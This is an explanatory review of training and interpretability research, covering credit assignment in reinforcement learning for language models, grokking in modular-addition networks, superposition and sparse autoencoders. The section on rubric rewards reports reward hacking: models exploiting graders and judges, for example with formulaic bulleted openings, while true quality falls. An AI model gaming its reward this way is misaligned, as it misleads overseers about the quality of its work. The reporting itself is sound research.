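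The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports about 500 tokens for a school-level arithmetic answer and an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a mathematics competition. In one software engineering setup, agents used about 131,000 tokens over 64 rounds of actions. If a wrong action in the third round makes such a run fail, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same blame.

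### Finer credit and its limits

*OPPO* (2026) defines a token's ideal credit as the change it makes to the expected reward. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Restating the problem leaves the chance at 50%, a key insight raises it to 90%, and a correct final answer raises it to 100%. The three steps get credits of 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, the final reward of 1 minus the 0.5 expected at the start. Without its division by the standard deviation, GRPO would give every token in all three steps a credit of 0.5.

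An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward at each point. When Kazemnejad and colleagues had such a network choose the best of five possible next steps in a mathematical solution, it did little better than chance for most of training. This may explain why methods that don't assign credit to individual tokens often perform as well as PPO.

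Their alternative, VinePPO, returns the model to an intermediate point in its answer, samples nine continuations and uses their average reward as the estimate. This works because a partial answer is text that the model can reread and continue. Sampling made each update slower, but a model with 1.1 billion weights matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. A model with seven billion weights did so in about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the time.

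A version that takes less compute corrects the reward for the whole answer without dividing it among tokens. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut each answer's reasoning at the 90% mark and sampled new endings. When the original was a short, correct answer to a hard problem, only 74% of the new endings were correct, so many of the originals had probably succeeded partly by luck.

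A 30-billion-weight model scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when trained with the average result of eight new endings as the reward, and 91.5% when trained with GRPO. The difference is roughly one problem out of 30, and the researchers used AIME scores to select the best version from each run. Results on coding were mixed. On one test, the same model scored 70.7% with the new method and 70.9% with GRPO.

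Another approach is to train a separate model to score every step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. DeepSeek later dropped step scoring while developing DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons, including that steps are hard to define, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that models tend to exploit the scorer.

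Some newer methods assign credit to individual steps without a separate scorer. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) bases this credit on changes in the model's confidence as it reasons, and reports higher average accuracy than GRPO and answers about 35% shorter.

Finer credit can also be much worse than uniform credit. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, scored each token by comparing its probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a misleading one. Between a correct and an incorrect competition answer, the correct one scored higher only 50.5% of the time. Training with token scores in five different ways gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone.

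In a biology task where the model was given the correct answer as a hint, similar scores favoured the correct response 81% to 92% of the time, and training with them improved accuracy. Precise credit therefore helps only if it favours successful responses, which researchers can check before training.

Some of the gains attributed to finer credit may come from extra information in the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), hint-based scores for individual tokens worked better than their average over a whole answer, but even the average beat GRPO, so finer credit doesn't explain all of the improvement.

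### When the reward is only a score

Reinforcement learning gives credit to whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that exploits a weakness in the grader. Researchers call this reward hacking. The policy gradient can be working correctly when this happens, since the exploit does raise the reward. The credit is misplaced only relative to what the designers wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites reward hacking as a reason to check reasoning tasks with fixed rules, because a model used as the grader becomes easier to exploit as training continues.

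Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no simple rule for checking an answer. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on medical rubrics, using a cheap judge to supply the reward. Every 20 updates, this judge and a stronger, more expensive one both graded answers to a separate set of questions.

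Both scores rose at first. After about 240 updates, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge may also make mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score rise while the other fell.

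Fixed criteria make such shortcuts easy to reinforce. For example, if a rubric always rewards good organization, a model can earn reward by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Each reward strengthens the habit. Because the same weights handle many tasks, training on a narrow task can also change behaviour on very different ones.

Yang and colleagues tried to weaken these habits by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each update, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria reduced the drop on the science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. The model still learned to satisfy the training judge at the expense of quality, but more slowly.

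## How small updates build a mechanism: the case of modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 5 hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Modular addition is one of very few tasks for which researchers can describe both the mechanism inside a trained network and how gradient updates built it.

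Each input number is a separate symbol, and each possible answer has its own output unit, so nothing in the encoding shows that the inputs are quantities. Learning the task is like filling the gaps in a table whose rows and columns have meaningless labels.

### Generalization long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as the training set. The network got almost all of the training examples right within 1,000 updates. It barely improved on the other half for 100,000 updates, and took nearly a million to get almost all of that half right. They called this delayed generalization "grokking". They also plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition, and in some of them the numbers formed a circle.

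Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The trained network represented each number n by cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), using five different values of ω, and combined them through identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(ω(x + y)) = cos(ωx) cos(ωy) − sin(ωx) sin(ωy)

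This turns adding numbers into adding angles. An angle repeats after a full turn, just as the remainder repeats after p steps.

Periodic patterns in the weights could have been a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues also removed individual frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the network relied on these five frequencies.

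### Waves in the weights

He, Wang and colleagues explained how training arrives at such a solution (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026). They used p = 23 and a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Each hidden unit has 23 input weights, one per number, and 23 output weights, one per possible answer. Given x and y, the unit adds its input weights for the two numbers and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. It then multiplies the result by each output weight and adds each product to the score of the corresponding answer. For their main experiments, they trained the network on all 529 pairs with AdamW and a step size of 0.0001.

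The weights were random at first. After training, each unit's weights followed two cosine waves almost exactly:

input weight for number n = α cos(ωn + φ)

output weight for answer z = β cos(ωz + ψ)

Here ω = 2πk/23, and the frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes across the 23 numbers. The waves have heights α and β, and the phases φ and ψ shift them sideways. Researchers call such waves Fourier features, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into frequencies. With 23 numbers there are 11 different frequencies, because a wave with 12 cycles passes through the same points as one with 11.

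Both waves in a unit had the same frequency, and the output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ. Together, the units covered all 11 frequencies, and all had waves of similar size. Within each frequency, the units' phases were spread evenly around the circle.

### Why the waves add numbers

The calculation is easiest to follow if each unit squares its total h instead of turning negative values into zero. He and colleagues made this substitution in the trained network, and it lost no accuracy. The original function equals (h + |h|)/2, and the h part cancels across units with evenly spread phases. The remaining |h| treats positive and negative totals alike, as squaring does. When they substituted h or h³, which keep the sign, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

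Leaving out the sizes, a unit's total for the inputs x and y is

h = cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

and its square is

h² = 2 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

The sum x + y now appears inside a single wave, and squaring has doubled the phase. The unit then multiplies this by its output weight for answer z, which is cos(ωz + 2φ). The result is

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) [cos(ω(x + y − z)) + 2 cos(ωz + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + z) + 4φ)]

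The first term in the brackets is largest when z is the correct answer. It doesn't depend on φ, because the doubled output phase cancels the phase produced by squaring, so it is the same for every unit with that frequency. The other two terms depend on φ and are positive for some units and negative for others, so they add up to zero when the phases are evenly spread.

A single frequency gives only weak evidence for the correct answer. At frequency 1, the wave is so broad that the answer next to the correct one scores 96% as high. The factor multiplying the wave also nearly vanishes when x and y are on opposite sides of the circle, falling to about 0.005 when they are 11 apart. Adding other frequencies helps because they are weak for different pairs, and the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

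The factor in front causes another error, which more units cannot remove. Since cos²(u) = (1 + cos(2u))/2, the total from N units with the same frequency is

(N/2) cos(ω(x + y − z)) + (N/4) [cos(ω(2x − z)) + cos(ω(2y − z))]

The last two waves peak at z = 2x and z = 2y, which are usually wrong. Over all 11 frequencies, the cosines sum to 11 if the number multiplied by ω is a multiple of 23, and to −½ otherwise. For 9 + 17, this gives the following scores.

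| Answer | Where it comes from | Score divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 + 17 = 26 | 5.25 |
| 18 | 2 × 9 | 2.375 |
| 11 | 2 × 17 = 34 | 2.375 |
| any other | | −0.5 |

He and colleagues call this pattern a "flawed indicator". A perfect indicator would peak only at the correct answer and be flat elsewhere. The false peaks do little harm because the network converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function. As training makes the weights larger, the gap between 5.25 and 2.375 widens in proportion, and the probability of the correct answer approaches 1. When x and y are equal, all three peaks fall on the correct answer.

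They also compared versions of the network with 128 units whose waves followed these formulas. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. The exact result assumes squaring, equal numbers of units per frequency and perfectly balanced phases. A trained network meets these conditions only approximately. For example, 512 units cannot be divided equally among 11 frequencies.

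### How one frequency wins

Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus 11 waves, one per frequency. A unit's random starting weights therefore contain a small amount of every frequency, each with its own sizes and phases. Training has to turn this mixture into a single wave.

He et al. analyzed the start of training for a network whose units square their summed inputs, which has very small starting weights and learns from the complete addition table. At the start, the network gives all 23 answers nearly the same probability. The error at each output is therefore about 1/23 for a wrong answer and 1/23 − 1 for the right one, regardless of what any unit does. As a result, each unit's gradient depends only on its own weights. Within a unit, each frequency also develops independently, because waves of different frequencies cancel when multiplied and summed over the whole table.

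The misalignment of a frequency is D = 2φ − ψ, the difference between the doubled input phase and the output phase. Its sizes and misalignment then change at approximately these rates:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The third equation explains the doubled phase. As in any layer, the gradient for an output weight is an error times an activation. The activation is the square of the neuron's input, so it contains a wave with phase 2φ, and each update adds a little of that wave to the output weights. The output phase turns towards 2φ while the input phase turns the other way, and D shrinks to zero.

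The first two equations explain why one frequency takes over. Growth is fastest when D is zero, and a wave misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks until its phases have turned far enough. Larger waves also grow disproportionately faster, because α and β multiply each other. Suppose two frequencies in a unit are perfectly aligned and have the same ratio of input to output size (√2 to 1), but one starts 10% larger. According to the equations, by the time the smaller one has grown tenfold, the larger one has grown a hundredfold.

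The frequencies do not suppress each other's growth at this stage, so a small initial advantage becomes a very large one. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They proved that, among frequencies that start with equal sizes, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably dominates. In principle, one could therefore predict from a unit's starting weights which frequency it will end up with.

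The starting weights have less influence on the network as a whole than on any single unit. With 512 units and random starting phases, every frequency becomes dominant in at least one unit, and the phases stay spread out. Two runs can therefore assign different frequencies to the same unit and still end up with the same overall mechanism. In a network that uses only a few of the available frequencies, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, the frequencies it uses can also differ between runs.

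These equations describe only early training, while the weights are still close to their starting size. Squaring also works poorly in practice, because a few well-aligned units grow so fast that they dominate the output and leave the others undeveloped. The original function avoids this, but it gives a unit with frequency k small components at multiples of k as well. The push towards the r-th multiple weakens as 1/r².

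### The stages of grokking

Training on the complete table leaves no pairs to test generalization on, so He and colleagues did another run with 75% of the pairs and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In this run, the network went through three stages.

The network first memorized the training examples, but unevenly. It adds the input weights for x and y, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same question. After about 1,000 steps, it had learned the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero. It learned those pairs later. By the end of this stage, it also got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only because it had seen them in the opposite order. It failed on every pair it had not seen in either order.

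The winning frequencies were already visible in the weights, mixed with noise from other frequencies. With part of the table missing, the waves no longer cancel exactly, which interferes with the race described above. In the second stage, the loss gradient continued to enlarge the dominant wave in each unit while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay was the main influence on the weights, which shrank as test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

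Nanda and colleagues had found a similar sequence by tracking the mechanism directly. Throughout training, they measured the loss with only the five important frequencies left in the output, and again with only those five removed. The network memorized the examples in the first 1,400 updates and built the trigonometric mechanism over the next 8,000, while the test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped only between updates 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. The mechanism had therefore developed gradually, even though test accuracy jumped suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely.

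The two studies differ on what memorization consists of. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the important frequencies played no part during the first stage, which suggests that the network memorized with one solution and later replaced it with another. By contrast, He and colleagues describe memorization as a noisy version of the final solution. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also suggests that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present during memorization. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30% of its table and He and colleagues' on 75%.

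Weight decay can favour the general solution because that solution needs smaller weights to fit the same examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how other researchers used this idea to predict two new effects and then observed both. In one, "ungrokking", a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only within a limited range of sizes, so a network can fit its training examples long before it reaches that range. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

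Whether weight decay is necessary depends on the setup. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization (methods that discourage overfitting). But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took a million updates to generalize. In their other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalize, compared with most of the alternatives they tried. The delay in generalizing occurs only when data is scarce. With enough examples, training and test performance improve together.

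### Why a complete account was possible

The task has only 529 possible inputs, so He and colleagues could train the network on all of them and check every answer, whereas nobody can list the possible inputs to a language model. The network was also small enough to read directly, because each unit's weights form two lists of 23 numbers that one can plot, one list for the input numbers and one for the answers.

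Researchers also knew the mathematics in advance. Modular addition treats every number alike, and waves are the natural way to describe anything with this symmetry, so they knew to look for frequencies. Because the complete table made the waves cancel exactly, He and colleagues could study each frequency separately. Even so, Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

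*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that even this case is only partly explained. According to the paper, existing work accounts for the competition between frequencies and the alignment of phases. But training does not have to find waves just because they can solve the task, so the paper examines which statistics of the training data lead the gradient to them.

### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

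Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular addition can learn quite different algorithms. They called the one found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It multiplies the representations of x and y to add their angles, so its score for the correct answer does not depend on how far apart x and y are. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle and finds which slice contains the midpoint. If x and y are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. The score therefore contains the factor |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|, whose square appears in He and colleagues' formula.

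Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a transformer whose fixed attention prevented it from multiplying its inputs in this way. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained many transformers with different amounts of attention. Those with more attention tended towards the Clock rather than the Pizza, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. By a strict threshold, only 34% of their one-layer transformers represented the numbers as clean circles.

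Two replies from an overlapping group of researchers dispute this picture. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed all the units with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. In hundreds of trained networks, the supposed Clock and Pizza designs both mapped the input pairs onto nearly the same disc, the shape you get by adding two points on a circle. They found this disc even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that received x and y through separate weights formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead, but flattening this surface in the right direction gives the disc.

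In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and that the correct answer is the only candidate in every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. Deeper networks, and networks that learn their own representation of the inputs, use about that many. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed input unit for each number use all the available frequencies, as He and colleagues' network did.

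Much of the disagreement depends on how abstractly an algorithm is described. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute things differently, and count both as versions of one general method. The claim that the Clock never arises is more specific and has good evidence in the designs tested. But both replies assume that first-layer units follow simple waves, so they do not cover the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also reports a "qualitatively different weight structure" in networks without attention.

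Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested whether the algorithm depends on the learning rule (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026). They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using several optimizers and a method that replaces the usual gradient with signals from a feedback controller. With some rules, the networks only memorized the examples, but every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm.

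The number of units the network used depended on the learning rule. With backpropagation and Adam, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 units, judging by how evenly the outgoing weights were spread. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every unit received the same amount of credit, without changing the gradients' directions. The number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In the standard version, weight decay had shrunk the weights of units that received little credit until those units hardly affected the output. This happened mostly during the delay before generalization.

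Deleting random units impaired the spread-out networks less than the concentrated ones. The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, largely by using units that had been unused.

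## Why a trained network is hard to read

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and record every activation for any input. With the training code and data, they can also record every gradient. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) therefore argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Some of that complexity may be irreducible, if much of what a network learns has no short description. But some of it has more specific causes, which are easiest to see in small examples.

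### Leftovers of early training

The loss depends only on a network's outputs. A tidy mechanism and an untidy one that give the same outputs therefore have the same loss, and the gradient does not favour the tidy one. Weight decay removes some of the clutter, as it did in the modular addition networks, but it favours small weights, which are not necessarily easier to read.

Class-selective units in image classifiers seem to be clutter of this kind. Such a unit responds much more strongly to one class of image, for example one breed of dog, than to the others. This makes it look like the easiest part of the network to understand, yet removing these units from a trained network often does little harm. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why they exist at all. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier,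 for 90 passes through a large set of labelled photographs, and scored each unit's selectivity as

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell within a few more passes in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, but stayed high in the last layers, which have to produce the class. Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers did more damage near the start of training than at the end, but at both points it did less damage than removing units at random.

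The researchers then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy for the rest of training, but the same penalty had almost no effect if it began after the first pass through the training data. Selective units apparently help the network start learning and then become unnecessary. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that they provide a crude shortcut to the answer while the network still behaves almost like a single layer. In these classifiers, the units that are easiest to label can therefore reveal more about how the network began learning than about how it works after training. The experiments cover only one family of image classifiers, so language models may differ.

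### Three features in two dimensions

Many other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer activations and then reconstruct the list.

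Suppose a network has to store three features in two activations. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results to get the two activations. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. Because of the angles between the directions, each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value, an effect called interference.

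| Features with value 1 | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the interference is negative and the last step sets negative values to zero. Two equally active features are each recovered at half their value. If their values are unequal, the weaker one can be lost. For example, with values of 1 and 0.4, the second reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes zero. Three equally active features cancel completely, so no method of reading could distinguish them from no active features.

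The code is orderly, but its units are hard to interpret one at a time. An activation of −0.5 in the first unit could come from feature 2 or from feature 3, and only the second unit shows which.

Whether this arrangement lowers the loss depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Two active features cost 0.5 and three cost 3, so the expected loss is

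3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The network could instead give two of the features their own units and always output p for the third, which gives an expected loss of p(1 − p). The triangle has a lower loss whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05 its loss is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.56, compared with 0.25.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks. With five features and two activations, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network kept them all, with their directions forming a pentagon. Changes between such arrangements were abrupt. Without the final step that removes negative values, superposition never reduced the loss.

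*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can help when features tend to occur together, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. The form of the loss also matters when a network has to compute with its features as well as store them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 hidden units had to apply a nonlinear function to 100 features. When the loss used squared errors, the trained network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the loss used errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven units, and each unit served ten to twelve features.

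A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, two features can have directions that are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the units. Each unit then responds to both features, although the features do not interfere. Random starting weights can also cause one unit to respond to several features, even in a network with enough units to separate them.

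There is good evidence of superposition in language models, at least at the output. These models have a direction for each token in their vocabulary, often more than fifty thousand directions in at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in all four families of open models they analyzed. The average squared overlap between directions was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as their small-scale theory predicted. But they treated tokens as the features, so their measurements do not show how the intermediate layers store more abstract features. Researchers have built tools to separate these features, with mixed success.

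### Many settings of the weights, one function

Even in a network without superposition, the value of a single weight has no fixed meaning. In the two-weight network used earlier, the weights 0.5 and 2 multiply the input by 1 overall, as would 1 and 1, or 5 and 0.2. The output depends only on the product of the weights, but the credit each weight receives depends on their individual values. In the earlier example, the original weights had gradients of −4 and −1, but the weights 1 and 1 would each get −2.

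The same freedom exists in larger networks whose units turn negative sums into zero. The output stays the same if all the weights into a hidden unit are doubled and all the weights out of it are halved, or if two hidden units are swapped together with all their connections. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! possible orderings for a layer of d hidden units, plus one free scale factor per unit. For the digit network with 500 hidden units, the number of orderings has 1,135 digits.

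There are even more ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. Attention compares two positions using the product of two weight matrices. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that multiplying one of these by any invertible matrix, with a compensating change to the other, leaves the attention component's output unchanged. This can change every number in both weight matrices.

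Weight decay narrows the choice somewhat. For example, it penalizes the pair 0.5 and 2 more than the pair 1 and 1, because the sum of the squares is larger. It penalizes all orderings equally.

A mechanism is still knowable despite these symmetries, because each version carries out the same steps under different labels or on a different scale. But the symmetries mean an explanation has to rest on relations between weights. In the modular addition network, the informative fact about a unit was that its output phase was twice its input phase, and reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change this.

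### What changes from run to run

Two training runs can also differ in ways that no relabelling removes. If they do, an explanation of one network may not apply to another trained in the same way. The universality hypothesis, by contrast, is that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that, if it is true, researchers could transfer knowledge from small models to the largest ones.

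Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review mixed evidence on how consistent a network's internal mechanisms are. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in language models across training checkpoints and model sizes. The overall mechanisms were consistent, but the units involved fluctuated considerably. Rivière and Trott looked for the attention components that help a model work out which sense of a word is meant, and found that the layers containing them varied with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices.

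The order of learning is more stable. Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble the overall frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, and later those of triples. According to Biderman and colleagues, this pattern holds across model sizes and architectures.

They conclude that a claim about what one numbered unit detects is usually at the wrong level of description, because a different unit may do the same job in the next run. But a more abstract description doesn't always solve the problem. When a model is only just able to learn a general rule, runs with different seeds can fall into separate groups with different internal mechanisms that generalize differently. These networks may perform equally well on familiar examples and differ only on unusual ones, so ordinary tests would miss the difference.

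### Fractured or converging representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more pessimistic view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that conventional gradient training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

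Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each generation. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

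A hidden unit in such a network has one activation for every pixel, so its complete behaviour can be shown as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden layers had irregular patterns, with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the skull.

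Combinations of units showed no hidden order either. The difference also appeared with two other images and with a simpler kind of unit. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start.

The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have acquired a single method of adding, or just enough separate methods to cover more cases. Correct outputs cannot settle the question because, as with the two skulls, networks that work differently inside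 can produce the same output. Studies of models' internal mechanisms offer stronger support, including one that found narrow rules about particular squares in an Othello model.

The contrary view is that good representations develop on their own as models and datasets grow, and that different models converge on similar ones. Simon and colleagues include shared representations among the regularities that lead them to expect a scientific theory of deep learning. The stable order of learning and the similar overlaps in four model families also fit this view. But these are similarities in broad statistics or in what networks represent, while Kumar and colleagues are concerned with how the weights produce those representations. Two models could represent the same things and still differ internally as much as the two skull networks do.

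Modular addition is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the fracture hypothesis, because gradient descent on one fixed objective produced a single method that worked for every pair of numbers. But modular addition is far more regular than language, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient training must cause fracture. They also acknowledge that more data might unify a fractured representation, perhaps through something like grokking. The network trained on a single skull did not need to use symmetry, because its training data included every pixel and it could draw the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to test whether it begins to represent their shared symmetry, but they have not yet run the experiment.

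## How much of a trained network can be reverse-engineered

Researchers who claim to have reverse-engineered part of a network may have found a feature, found a circuit, or explained a capability. Finding a feature means identifying a direction in the activations that tracks some property of the input, such as a mention of Texas. Finding a circuit means showing how several features or units combine to produce a particular output. Explaining a capability means describing a method that accounts for the network's behaviour across a whole task, including its mistakes. Researchers have done this for modular addition, where they could check every possible input. In language models they have found millions of features and a number of circuits, but they have not explained any broad ability to the same standard.

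### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand, to separate features stored in superposition. It takes the activations h from one layer, converts them into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and tries to rebuild h from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

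z = σ(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each number in z is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The function σ removes negative values, and b₁ and b₂ are adjustable constants. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes lists with many active features, and α sets how much this matters.

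The earlier example of three features in two activations shows why the penalty is necessary. Both w₁ + w₂ and 2w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ reconstruct the activations (0.5, 0.87) exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. If R is the sum of the feature strengths, it is 2 for the first version and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours the simpler one.

To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then check whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, or suppress the feature and see how the output changes.

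Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often find different features. If these features were the network's natural parts, both autoencoders should find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted two features as a match if their directions were within about 46 degrees. This is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders of three sizes.

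| Features in the autoencoder | Share that reappeared in another run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

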